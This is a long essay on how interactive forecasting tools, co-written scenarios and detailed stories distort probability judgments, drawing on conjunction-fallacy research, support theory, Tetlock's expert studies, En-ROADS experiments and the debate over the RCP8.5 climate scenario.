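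The extra risk-taking may not last. Bradbury, Hens and Zeisberger (2017), in *How Persistent are the Effects of Experience Sampling on Investor Behavior?*, let people adjust their investments over many simulated trading days. Sampling affected their first decision, as before, but had no lasting effect on how much risk they took.

In the 2015 experiments, the simulated returns came from the same distribution as the return that determined each student's payment, so the simulation was guaranteed to use the right distribution. Ordinary investors have no such guarantee. They can draw a million returns from the past 20 years without learning whether the next 20 will be similar, even if the tool carries every warning that regulators require.

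### What sliders leave out

Sliders usually let readers explore *parameter uncertainty*, or uncertainty about the numbers in a model, such as a growth rate. They usually don't let readers explore *structural uncertainty*, which is about which causes the model includes, how they are connected, and whether its output means what people think it means.

Suppose a website forecasts when some measure of AI ability will reach 1,024 times its current level, which takes ten doublings. The model assumes that every doubling takes the same time, and a slider lets the reader set that time from five to seven months, so the forecast ranges from 50 to 70 months. A reader who tries every setting may conclude that the answer is about five years whatever she assumes.

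Now suppose the first doubling takes six months but each one after that takes 10% longer than the last. The total is

6 × (1.1¹⁰ − 1) / 0.1 ≈ 96 months.

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the total is about 39 months. Both results fall outside the range the slider can produce, even though the starting doubling time of six months is in the middle of its settings. The reader has thoroughly tested the forecast for errors in the doubling time, but not for the error of assuming that it stays constant.

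A second slider for whether doublings speed up or slow down would make the website much more informative by letting visitors change an assumption that is otherwise fixed. But designers can only add sliders for alternatives they have thought of, and a slider for the pace of progress won't help if the measure stops tracking the abilities that matter. The AI Futures Project's forecasting model, whose parameters visitors can adjust online, has the same limit.

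The ends of a slider's scale also suggest what is plausible, and a reader who never touches the slider sees only the default. Unless the site shows how likely each setting is, five months and seven months look equally reasonable. A reader can also pick whichever setting gives the answer she already wanted, then credit that answer to the model. Interactivity would then make her more confident in her own opinion, not in the forecast.

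Users can also see what a slider does without knowing why. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described an *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people think they understand everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, but rate their understanding lower after trying to explain how the devices work. A forecasting model is easier to operate than to explain, so it could well produce the same illusion. Researchers could test this by asking users to explain the model, or to predict what a slider will do before they move it.

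### Climate policy simulators

The most widely studied tool of this kind is En-ROADS, a climate policy simulator from the nonprofit Climate Interactive and MIT's Sloan School of Management. Users adjust policies such as a carbon price and immediately see the projected effect on global temperature through 2100. The output is a projection rather than a forecast because it assumes governments adopt those policies.

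An En-ROADS user can set a very high carbon price without getting it through a parliament. This design choice matters to anyone who treats the result as a forecast, because reaching 1.5°C by moving sliders doesn't show how likely governments are to adopt those policies. MIT Sloan's *En-ROADS and C-ROADS in the Literature* (2026) lists a paper by Di Benedetto and colleagues on how political processes affect the feasibility of policies in climate-economy models.

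The developers of the En-ROADS climate simulator and their collaborators report good results from workshops. In *Interactive simulation with En-ROADS spurs climate action among decision-makers* (2026), Rooney-Varga, Cheney and colleagues surveyed people in government, business and nonprofits before and after they used the simulator. MIT Sloan (2026) says participants understood climate solutions better, felt more personally connected to the issue and were more likely to take action. According to Climate Interactive's *New Study* (2025), which covers more than 1,200 players of a role-playing game based on En-ROADS, many players took real-world action that they attributed to the game.

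These results don't isolate the simulator's effect. The workshops also had facilitators, and players in the game negotiated with one another, either of which might explain much of the change. People who have just spent hours on climate policy may also give the answers they think the organizers want.

A randomized experiment in Germany tested En-ROADS without the workshop. Its 249 students spent eight minutes either using the simulator online or looking at screenshots of it. Those who used the simulator rated carbon pricing as more effective than the screenshot group did, and taxes on fossil fuels as less effective. Since the two policies work in similar ways, this may partly reflect how far the simulator's slider for each policy goes. Using the simulator made no detectable difference to the students' concern about climate change or their motivation to act.

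Using En-ROADS had its largest effect on confidence. Students who had used it agreed much more strongly than those who had only seen pictures that tools like it helped them tell effective climate policies from ineffective ones. They may have been right, since they had tried the tool. But the experiment didn't test how accurately students could judge policies, so it can't show whether they had gained a skill or only an illusion of understanding.

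It is also unclear how much the quality of the model matters. In *Designing for impact*, Kapmeier, Jones and Sterman (2026) propose that a simulator's rigour, transparency and ease of use all affect what people learn and do, but they leave testing this to future research. One experiment would be to put the same interface on a good model and a bad one. If people found both equally convincing, they would be responding to the interface rather than to the quality of the model.

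### Writing your own future

Readers of an ordinary scenario can at most choose between branches. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write scenarios about their own lives with help from AI. After participants entered some personal details, the system wrote an opening, generated ways the scenario's event might affect them, and suggested short continuations as they wrote for six or seven minutes.

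The first experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to American science funding. Participants imagined having to wait 14 months to see a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. The second, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites. In both, the researchers compared using the system to explore the issue with reading an expert-written story on the same issue and with using the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

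They measured attitudes to policy and *psychological closeness*, which is how concrete and personally relevant a risk feels. The table gives the system's effects in standard deviations.

| Issue and outcome | Compared with the expert's story | Compared with unrelated writing |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding: closeness | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| Science funding: attitudes | 0.16 | 0.10 (not significant) |
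| Satellite security: closeness | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Satellite security: attitudes | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The system made both risks feel closer by similar amounts, but it changed attitudes about satellites much more than attitudes about science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect people had firmer opinions about science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage over the previous two years. In the science experiment, attitudes shifted among people who knew little about the issue (by 0.32 and 0.21 standard deviations) and hardly at all among the rest. The satellite experiment showed a similar pattern, but the difference between the groups was clear only in the comparison with unrelated writing.

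Neither measure is a probability, so the results don't show that people thought either event more likely. Some of the change in attitudes may also have been warranted. Many participants said they had learned how much they relied on satellites for things like card payments, which is a good reason to care more about protecting them. But the system would presumably work just as well for a made-up risk, and the researchers warn about this kind of misuse.

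The controls don't show whether interactivity caused the effects. In the science experiment, the expert's story was about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new treatment, while participants using the system wrote about delays to their own care. The two conditions so differed in plot, personal detail and who did the writing. Participants given the unrelated task still co-wrote, but not about the issue. To isolate interactivity, the researchers would have needed a group who read a finished, personalized story about the same event.

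A sense of control may not have been what persuaded people. Participants who felt more in charge of the story didn't have more favourable attitudes to the policy (r = 0.04), and attitudes didn't vary with how many of the AI's suggestions participants accepted. These are only correlations, but they don't fit an explanation based on the illusion of control.

Specific details helped some participants and put off others. The 14-month wait was among the most common reasons people gave both for the science story working and for it failing. One participant found the satellite story "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Complaints about plausibility were more common in the satellite experiment, yet attitudes changed more there.

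## Why does a detailed story about the future seem likelier than it is?

Adding a detail to a forecast can make it more convincing without making it any more likely to come true. A forecast of a flood that drowns a thousand people comes true whatever causes the flood, while a forecast of an earthquake that causes such a flood comes true only if an earthquake is the cause. According to the *conjunction rule* of probability theory, a combination of events can't be more probable than any of the events in it. People who judge the combination more probable than one of its parts commit the *conjunction fallacy*.

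A scenario is usually a long combination of events. Suppose a story has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole story is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 33%.

A reader could be right to find every step of a story likely and still be wrong to expect the whole story to come true. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the steps before it, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%.

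A story's probability depends on how closely its steps are connected. If the first of five steps has an 80% chance, and each later step has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about a 65% chance. A tightly connected plot can therefore be a good reason to believe a story, though the whole story still can't be more likely than any one of its steps.

The 33% is the chance of this particular story. Its ending may be much more likely, because it could come about in other ways. If the ending still has a 40% chance when the story fails, its total chance is 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.4, or about 60%. Multiplying the probabilities of many steps and treating the result as the chance of the ending is the opposite mistake, because it underestimates how likely the ending is.

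### The invasion of Poland

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether professional forecasters follow the conjunction rule. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, they questioned 115 participants, most of them analysts from industry, universities or research institutes. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would suspend relations. The second group gave higher estimates.

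The researchers found the same pattern with two other pairs of forecasts, one of which they gave to students. The table shows geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers.

| Outcome in 1983 | Cause added to the story | Estimate without the cause | Estimate with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and Soviet Union suspend relations | Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.14% | 0.47% |
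| US oil consumption falls by 30% | Dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood drowns over 1,000 people in North America (students) | Earthquake in California | 2.2% | 3.1% |

Tversky and Kahneman think the added cause works as an anchor. People find it easier to judge how likely an invasion would be to end diplomatic relations than how likely both events are to happen. They start from their high answer to the easier question and don't lower it enough to allow for the chance that there is no invasion. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that the effect was smaller for oil because anyone asked about a large fall in consumption thinks of higher prices anyway.

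A cause should therefore add most to a story's believability when readers wouldn't have thought of it themselves. In another of their experiments, students read about a secretive businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by probability. Some lists included the possibility that he had killed an employee, and others that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police. Of the students whose list gave no motive, 23% ranked the killing as more likely than the businessman being a drug addict, compared with 50% of those whose list included the motive.

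Each forecaster in Istanbul judged only one version, so no individual broke the conjunction rule. We also can't tell from the averages which group was wrong. The forecasters who read about Poland may have estimated too high because the story was persuasive, or the others may have estimated too low because they didn't think of Poland. We can conclude only that at least one of the two averages was off by a factor of about 1.8 or more, whatever the right probabilities were.

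People also break the rule when they see both options together. In the best-known example, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a bright, outspoken woman of 31 who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 students which was more probable, and 85% chose "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" over "Linda is a bank teller". Feminism fits the description, and the researchers argue that people judged how well each option fitted it (its *representativeness*) instead of how probable the option was.

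People with relevant expertise made similar errors. In a series of medical problems, doctors ranked symptoms by how likely a patient was to have them. For a woman with a blood clot in the lung, the options included partial paralysis, which is very unusual in such cases, and partial paralysis with shortness of breath, a typical symptom. Across the problems, an average of 91% of the doctors' rankings put the combination above the unusual symptom alone.

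### Did people misunderstand the question?

In everyday speech, "probable" doesn't always refer to a mathematical probability. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, argue that many people who choose the feminist bank teller are making a sensible guess about what the experimenter means. Because the experimenter has just described Linda's life, these people assume the description matters to the answer. It doesn't matter if the question is about mathematical probability, since feminist bank tellers can't outnumber bank tellers whatever Linda is like. But if "probable" means something like "plausible given what you've read", the description is relevant and the feminist bank teller is a reasonable choice.

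To test this, they gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom broke the rule. They then asked the students to explain the word "probability" to an imaginary participant who didn't know enough German to understand it. Only 7 of the 39 explanations were mathematical, and the most common was "possibility". When 20 other students estimated how many of 200 women like Linda fitted each description, none broke the rule.

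In another experiment, some students rated how typical Linda was of each group before they judged the probabilities. Because they had already used the description, they had less reason to think that the probability question was also about it. The share who broke the rule fell from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among students who had to think aloud.

Misreading "probable" as "plausible" can't explain all of Tversky and Kahneman's results. In one experiment, they described a die with four green faces and two red ones and asked people to bet on a sequence that might appear in 20 rolls. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, so it could never appear without the shorter one appearing too. Of the 125 people playing for a real $25 prize, 65% bet on the longer sequence, which looked more like the output of a mostly green die. The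 question didn't contain the word "probable". The Istanbul forecasters did have to judge probability, but they answered in percentages, which makes it less likely that they read the word as "plausible".

Hertwig also suspected that some participants misread "and". "Bank tellers and active feminists" could mean everyone in either group, just as "we invited friends and colleagues" doesn't mean that every guest was both. Kahneman disagreed, and the two ran joint experiments with Barbara Mellers as referee. *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) describes the experiments. Students estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a description. Each student judged only one of the descriptions in the table, sometimes along with unrelated "fillers" such as high school teachers.

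| Description | One filler | No fillers | Five fillers, ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Both, joined by "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Both, joined by "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Both, joined by "who are" | 34.6 | 23.1 | – |

With fillers, students gave higher numbers for feminist bank tellers than for bank tellers, even when the wording was clear. Without fillers, the effect disappeared when the wording was clear but remained when it used the ambiguous "and". Neither side had predicted this. They agreed that fillers lead people to compare descriptions with one another, and that this makes the error more likely. Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one of several causes, and Kahneman accepted that people can overcome representativeness under some conditions.

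The effect also depends on the story. Students estimated how many people like a second character, James, a rebellious college dropout from an artistic family, were Republicans and how many were Republican artists. With one filler, they made no such error about him. According to FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, a 2021 replication by Chandrashekar and colleagues found the effect for Linda but not for James, and found no support for the idea that ambiguous wording causes the effect.

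These experiments differ from reading a long scenario. Someone judging a single clear sentence can notice that its second half narrows the group, but a reader many pages into a story has probably lost track of how many conditions it includes. If readers do confuse "probable" with "plausible", that is itself a problem for forecasts, because they may repeat as probable a story that its author offered only as plausible.

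### Imagining and explaining an outcome

Merely imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked some students to imagine Jimmy Carter winning the upcoming 1976 American presidential election and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter win thought it more likely than the others did. Earlier studies had found that explaining a hypothetical event makes it seem more likely, perhaps because people find causes for it. Carroll proposed a simpler explanation, that people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can picture it, a habit psychologists call the *availability heuristic*.

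Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter found in 1982 that people who imagined winning a contest, or being arrested for a crime, became more likely to think it could happen to them. To test whether imagining also affects behaviour, they told some householders about the advantages of cable television and asked others to imagine enjoying those advantages. About 20% of the first group later subscribed, compared with about 47% of the second.

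The psychologist Derek Koehler reviewed this research in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). He argued that people who imagine or explain an outcome temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it accounts for what they know. They frame the problem around that outcome, interpret evidence in its favour and look for information relevant to it. They pay less attention to other possibilities, and some of the extra confidence remains afterwards. More recent work also supports a link between explanation and confidence. Tešić and Hahn note that people find some explanations, such as simple ones, more believable than others.

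The extra confidence seems unwarranted, because the experimenter chose which candidate each student would imagine winning, and that choice had nothing to do with who would win. This holds even though a student who tries to explain a Carter victory might remember a real advantage that Carter had.

If Koehler is right, the people who write scenarios may be most at risk of overconfidence. They may spend months assuming that the story is true as they work out what would happen next, while a reader does so for an hour. They also learn a lot about the subject, so some of their added confidence may be justified. Explaining a different outcome as well is a partial remedy. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman showed in 1995 that it made people less biased towards the outcome they had already explained.

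### What the story leaves out

A story about one future usually has little detail about the others. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler developed a theory of how this affects people's judgments in *Support Theory* (1994). They propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of *support*, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is

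s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s(A) is the support for A and s(B) is the support for B. Describing a possibility in more detail, which Tversky and Koehler call *unpacking*, generally increases its support.

Suppose a reader compares the outcome of a scenario with "something else", and each has a support of 3. She will give the outcome a 50% chance. If an author describes several ways the outcome could come about and its support rises to 5, she will give it 5/8, or about 63%. If the author instead describes several alternatives to the outcome and their support rises from 3 to 6, she will give the outcome 3/9, or about 33%. The outcome is the same in each case, and she may have learned nothing new.

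Doctors' judgments fit this theory. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 52 expert physicians the case of a 67-year-old man admitted to hospital with a heart attack. Each estimated the chance of one of four outcomes, and the averages were:

- dying during this hospital stay: 14%
- leaving hospital but dying within a year: 26%
- living for between one and ten years: 55%
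- living for more than ten years: 69%.

The man can have only one of these futures, but the averages add up to 164%. The researchers also asked medical students about the same patient, but only whether he would survive his hospital stay. Half estimated the chance that he would survive and half the chance that he would die, and the averages, 78% and 21%, add up to 99%. So people seem to overestimate a specific possibility when the alternatives are several and unnamed, rather than overestimating whatever they're asked about.

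People are also bad at noticing that a possibility is missing. Engineers use *fault trees*, diagrams that sort the ways a system could fail into branches. In *Fault trees*, a 1978 study, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed people a tree of reasons why a car might not start. Its branches included a flat battery, an empty fuel tank and, last, "all other problems". People who saw the full tree thought that the last branch would account for about 8% of failures.

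Other people saw a tree without three of the branches, including those for the starting and ignition systems. Failures from the missing branches now belonged under "all other problems", so people should have estimated that category at about 47%, but they estimated it at only 14%. Experienced mechanics also underestimated how much was missing.

In the same study, describing the whole tree or some of its branches in more detail changed people's estimates only slightly. Splitting one branch into two had a clearer effect, as people then thought it accounted for more failures. Presenting an outcome as several separate dangers, or leaving out competing outcomes, may therefore do more to make a scenario believable than describing one danger at length.

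### Experts who imagined too many futures

If the trouble is that a story covers only one future, writing several might solve it. Businesses and governments have long used sets of scenarios this way. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested the practice on political experts and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

Tetlock asked participants to judge the probabilities of possible futures for Canada, where Quebec might secede, and for Japan. They first judged broad outcomes, then worked through more specific stories about how those outcomes might come about and judged those too. The outcomes excluded one another and covered every possibility, so their probabilities should have added up to one, but after the exercise the total was well over one. Participants had found each story convincing while thinking about it and hadn't lowered the probabilities of the others enough.

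This error is easy to see without knowing what later happened in Canada or Japan. If someone's probabilities add up to 1.5, dividing each by 1.5 makes them add up to 1, so a 30% chance becomes 20%. But if vivid stories inflated some of the probabilities more than others, those will still be too high after the division.

The exercises had more effect on the people Tetlock called *foxes*, who draw on many ideas and readily change their minds, than on *hedgehogs*, who explain most things with one big idea. Yet foxes had been the better forecasters in the rest of his research. When events surprised them, foxes changed their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that Bayes' rule required and hedgehogs by only 19%, according to Collins in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. The openness that helps people learn from events may also make them easier to persuade with stories. Hedgehogs were less affected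 mainly because they dismissed any future that didn't fit their big idea.

### Getting lost in a story

Tetlock's participants were analysing scenarios, but someone who reads a scenario as a story may also become absorbed in it, which psychologists call *narrative transportation*. Melanie Green and Timothy Brock studied this in 2000 with a story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a young girl to death in a shopping centre. Readers who felt more absorbed agreed more with beliefs that the story implied, such as that psychiatric patients need closer supervision. They also noticed fewer "false notes" when asked to mark anything that didn't ring true. It made little difference whether the story was presented as fact or fiction.

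Green and Brock mostly measured how absorbed readers were, so people who already agreed with the story may have found it more absorbing. Experiments that randomly assign people to read a story are better evidence that stories persuade. Kurt Braddock and James Dillard combined the results of such experiments in 2016 and reported the effects as correlations. A correlation of 0.17 is equivalent to a difference of about a third of a standard deviation between people who received a story and people who didn't.

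| What the experiments measured | Number of results | Average effect (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 37 | 0.17 |
| Attitudes | 40 | 0.19 |
| Intentions | 28 | 0.17 |
| Behaviour | 5 | 0.23 |

These figures show that people who receive a story tend to move towards its message, but not that a story persuades better than a plain account of the same facts. Fuyuan Shen, Vivian Sheer and Ruobing Li made that comparison for health messages in 2015. The average advantage of stories was a correlation of only 0.063, equivalent to about an eighth of a standard deviation, and for printed stories it wasn't statistically significant. This comparison is more relevant to the effects of presentation, because people who publish a forecast as a story could usually have published it as a report.

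Neither analysis shows how much a story changes the probability a reader assigns to a future event. Most of the experiments measured agreement with statements about health or social issues, and even the "beliefs" were mostly about the present. A change on an agreement scale, like a change in trust ratings, has no fixed equivalent in percentage points. The experiments on co-written futures have the same limitation.

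Still, the small average effects are a reason to be cautious about generalizing from the more dramatic Linda and Poland results. Tversky and Kahneman point out that they designed their problems to produce errors, so the problems can't show how common such errors are. Published scenarios vary widely in how absorbing they are, and many readers resist them.

### When a story corrects a belief

People can also underestimate an outcome's probability because they can't think of how it would happen. In another of Redelmeier and colleagues' experiments, 59 doctors read about a young woman with abdominal pain. Some estimated the probabilities of two named diagnoses and of "none of the above", and gave the last an average of 50%. The others also saw three more diagnoses, including appendicitis, and gave those three and "none of the above" a combined 69%, although together these covered the same possibilities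 as the first group's "none of the above". The shorter list had probably led some doctors to overlook appendicitis, a common cause of such pain.

The Istanbul result may be partly of this kind. In 1982 Poland was under martial law, and a Soviet invasion was a real possibility. A forecaster who hadn't connected an invasion with a diplomatic break had good reason to raise her estimate when she read the longer version. The group that saw only the short version may have been less accurate.

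Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities. They also note that the most probable statement isn't always the most useful. A forecast of 6% to 9% inflation may be more useful than a forecast of 3% to 12%, even though the narrower one is more likely to be wrong. A specific story can be useful to planners for the same reason, which is partly why climate researchers write storylines about possible futures without saying how likely they are.

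A story that reveals a neglected possibility can justifiably raise a reader's estimate, but it can also raise it too far. Suppose a reader gives some disaster a 2% chance because she can think of only one unlikely way for it to happen. A scenario shows her a second way, and after thinking it over she gives that a 5% chance. If the two can't both happen, she should now put the disaster at 7%, more than three times her original estimate. If she finishes the scenario believing that the disaster has a 30% chance, the new possibility justifies only 5 points of the 28-point rise. Unless she learned something else from the story, the other 23 points are over-belief.

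The 5% may be too high, because she estimated it just after reading a vivid account of the event. She could ask how likely the second way would have seemed if she had read about it in one dull sentence. She could also look for ways the disaster might not happen, since someone writing a frightening story has little reason to include them.

Training may help people use scenarios without being misled by them. In a long-running forecasting tournament that Tetlock helped to lead, some forecasters were trained in probabilistic reasoning and others in developing scenarios. According to Collins in *Better forecasting*, the scenario training taught people to examine their assumptions and consider the best and worst cases, but also to check that their probabilities added up to 100%. The training took less than an hour a year, and Collins considers the programme a rare case in which teaching people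 about their biases improved their decisions.

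## What happened when climate scenarios were published without probabilities?

To project warming, climate scientists must assume how much greenhouse gas people will emit, which depends on population, wealth, technology and politics. They therefore use a set of scenarios. Each begins with a storyline, such as a world of rival regional blocs or one of rapid growth powered by fossil fuels. Researchers turn the storyline into numbers and enter them into an *integrated assessment model*, which simulates the economy, energy use and farming, and produces a path of emissions to 2100. Other groups then run that path through climate models to project temperature and rainfall.

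Turning a climate projection into a forecast requires some idea of how likely its emissions path is. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 emissions scenarios without giving any of them a probability, stating that there was "no single most likely, 'central,' or 'best-guess' scenario".

### Should a scenario come with odds?

In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), the climatologist Stephen Schneider argued that policymakers need to know how likely serious warming is. He warned that if experts didn't supply probabilities, users of the scenarios would supply their own.

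Some users soon assigned probabilities themselves. In July 2001 the climate scientists Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper published a probabilistic projection of warming. Since the IPCC had given no odds, they treated 35 of its scenarios as equally likely. This made the odds depend on how many scenarios of each kind the IPCC happened to write, so equal weighting was not neutral. Suppose 7 of the 35 exceed some level of emissions, which gives a 20% chance of exceeding it. If the IPCC had written seven more variations on those high-emissions scenarios, the chance would have been 14 in 42, or 33%, without any new evidence about the future.

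Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped to write the scenarios, replied to Schneider in *Nature*. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated measurements, while future emissions depend on choices that people haven't made yet and that can't be observed repeatedly. They thought assigning probabilities to those choices would make expert opinion look like measurement.

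Future emissions will happen only once and depend on people's choices, which is a good argument against treating their odds as frequencies. But a probability can also express a degree of belief, as when people put odds on an election, which also happens once and depends on choices. Forecasting emissions is more complicated, though, because a widely believed forecast of disaster might lead governments to prevent it.

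One way around the dispute is to assign probabilities only to how the climate responds to emissions. In *Probabilistic assessment of "dangerous" climate change and emissions pathways*, Schneider and Mastrandrea (2005) took several emissions pathways as given and estimated how likely each was to cross various thresholds for dangerous warming. This is useful to a government deciding which pathway to aim for, but less useful to an engineer designing a sea wall, who can't choose the world's emissions and needs some idea of which pathway they will follow.

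### What a storyline hides

In 2008 Granger Morgan and David Keith, who study energy and climate policy, argued that detailed storylines worsen the systematic overconfidence seen in past projections of energy use. The storylines invite the conjunction fallacy, and each added detail makes it harder to think of other ways of reaching the same outcome, so analysts underestimate the range of possible outcomes.

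Two later scenarios show how a storyline can leave out very different paths to the same outcome. In both, *radiative forcing*, the extra heating caused mainly by greenhouse gases, reaches 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100. In the first, RCP8.5, the population grows to 12 billion, while incomes and technology improve slowly. *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario* (Hausfather, 2019) explains that in the second, SSP5-8.5, the population peaks in 2050 and then shrinks, while the economy grows very fast. Someone who read only the first might think slower population growth would rule out such high forcing.

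Morgan and Keith proposed starting from the needs of a particular decision maker. Analysts would identify the quantity that matters to her, look for as many ways as possible that it could turn out high, middling or low, and then assign probabilities to ranges of values instead of telling a few stories. Any exact path has almost no chance of coming true, but a range can have a useful probability.

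Detlef van Vuuren, who has helped to design several generations of scenarios, used similar reasoning when he told Hausfather that a forcing of 6 or 7 was more likely than 8.5 in a world without climate policy. Many combinations of population, growth and fuel use lead to 6 or 7, while only a few lead to 8.5. For example, if four independent factors are each equally likely to push emissions up or down, all four push them up in 1 case out of 16, while two push them up and two push them down in 6 out of 16.

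This doesn't fully answer Grübler and Nakicenovic, because somebody still has to judge how likely each factor is. But those judgements are now visible, so others can argue with them.

### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

RCP8.5 was one of four "representative concentration pathways" that researchers prepared for climate modellers around 2010. The others had forcings of 2.6, 4.5 and 6.0. The researchers wanted pathways that covered the range in the literature and were far enough apart to produce clearly different climates. They placed RCP8.5 at roughly the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy. The percentile only ranks it among scenarios that somebody had chosen to write, so it doesn't imply a 10% chance that a world without climate policy would exceed RCP8.5.

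RCP8.5 was published without a likelihood, yet hundreds of papers called it "business as usual", implying that it would happen if governments did nothing. Hausfather attributes the label partly to the design of the set of four scenarios. RCP8.5 was the only one without any climate policy, so it was the obvious choice to represent inaction when researchers wanted to compare it with action. The socioeconomic scenarios covering a range of no-policy worlds came out in 2017, about five years late.

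The wording also added to the confusion. In 2011, Keywan Riahi and colleagues, who developed RCP8.5, described it as "a high-emission business as usual scenario". They meant that it was at the high end of the business-as-usual scenarios, but other people dropped "high-emission" and kept "business as usual". Riahi later told Hausfather that he wished he had been clearer.

Schneider was right that users would supply their own odds. They treated one scenario, RCP8.5, as the expected one rather than giving each scenario equal odds. The papers show how researchers labelled RCP8.5, but not what probability ordinary readers gave it.

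Attempts to estimate its probability have produced very different answers:

- Energy experts gave RCP8.5 a 5% chance among possible worlds without climate policy, according to Hausfather.
- A study co-authored by the economist William Nordhaus, which Hausfather also cites, gave the world a 35% chance of exceeding it by 2100.
- *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* reports a chance well below 1% that emissions in 2100 will exceed those in its successor, SSP5-8.5.

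These estimates aren't directly comparable, because they rest on different policy assumptions and come from different years. But they differ enough to support Grübler and Nakicenovic's doubts that experts could agree on odds. The estimates also support Schneider, since even a 35% probability would have been a reason not to call RCP8.5 the expected outcome.

### The argument over the label

By 2019 coal use had fallen slightly from its 2014 peak, while RCP8.5 required it to grow to about 6.5 times its current level by 2100. In January 2020 Zeke Hausfather and the climate policy researcher Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that calling RCP8.5 "business as usual" was misleading. One of their concerns, according to E&E News' *Worst climate scenario probably won’t happen, scientists say*, was that the label could make the Paris Agreement's goals seem less achievable than they are. Believing too much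 in a frightening scenario can therefore discourage action as well as encourage it.

Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5 later that year. Woodwell Climate Research Center's *“Worst case” CO2 emissions scenario is best match for assessing climate risk* summarizes their case. Total emissions since 2005 had been within 1% of RCP8.5, and they considered it the best match for current and stated policies up to mid-century. They thought that period mattered more for most decisions than the distant future.

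The 1% match is weaker evidence than it sounds. Peters had already noted that every scenario looks on track in its early years, because researchers start them all from the same base year. If several scenarios would have matched almost as well, the likelihood ratio between them is close to 1. Running totals of emissions also respond slowly when annual emissions stop growing. Annual emissions over the past decade have been closer to RCP4.5, according to McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*. The argument about time horizons is better, since a flood planner working to 2050 doesn't need to know how much coal people will burn in 2100. But it only justifies using the pathway up to 2050. It doesn't justify describing the pathway's warming in 2100 as the likely result of current policies.

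Other climate scientists objected to different parts of the critique. Michael Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*, contrasted Hausfather's expectation of about 3°C of warming with the usual range of 3°C to 5°C based on IPCC projections. High forcing is also still worth studying because warming can release more greenhouse gas from thawing permafrost and other natural sources, so the climate could reach a high forcing with lower human emissions than those in RCP8.5. When researchers ran climate models on RCP8.5's emissions and let the carbon cycle respond, the average forcing was 8.75 W/m² instead of 8.5.

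In *BAU wow wow* (2020), Gavin Schmidt was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual" but didn't think the change was very substantive. That may be right for a climate modeller, since the label doesn't change the simulation, but the label determines whether readers expect the roughly 4.3°C of warming that the IPCC projected under RCP8.5 or see it as a risk to insure against. As Climate Matters' *RCP-8.5* notes, the IPCC itself stated in 2022 that researchers shouldn't present such scenarios as business as usual.

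### The 2026 scenarios

In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues published *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7*, which describes the design of seven scenarios that will feed into the next IPCC assessment. The scenarios have plain names such as High, Medium and Very Low. They now judge emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, climate policy and recent emissions trends.

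Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, ran the highest scenario of each generation through the same simple climate model.

| Highest scenario | IPCC assessment | Warming in 2100 (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| A1FI | Third and fourth (2001, 2007) | 4.6°C (3.5–6.1) |
| RCP8.5 | Fifth (2013) | 4.9°C (3.7–6.5) |
| SSP5-8.5 | Sixth (2021) | 4.6°C (3.5–6.2) |
| High | Seventh (in preparation) | 3.3°C (2.6–4.4) |

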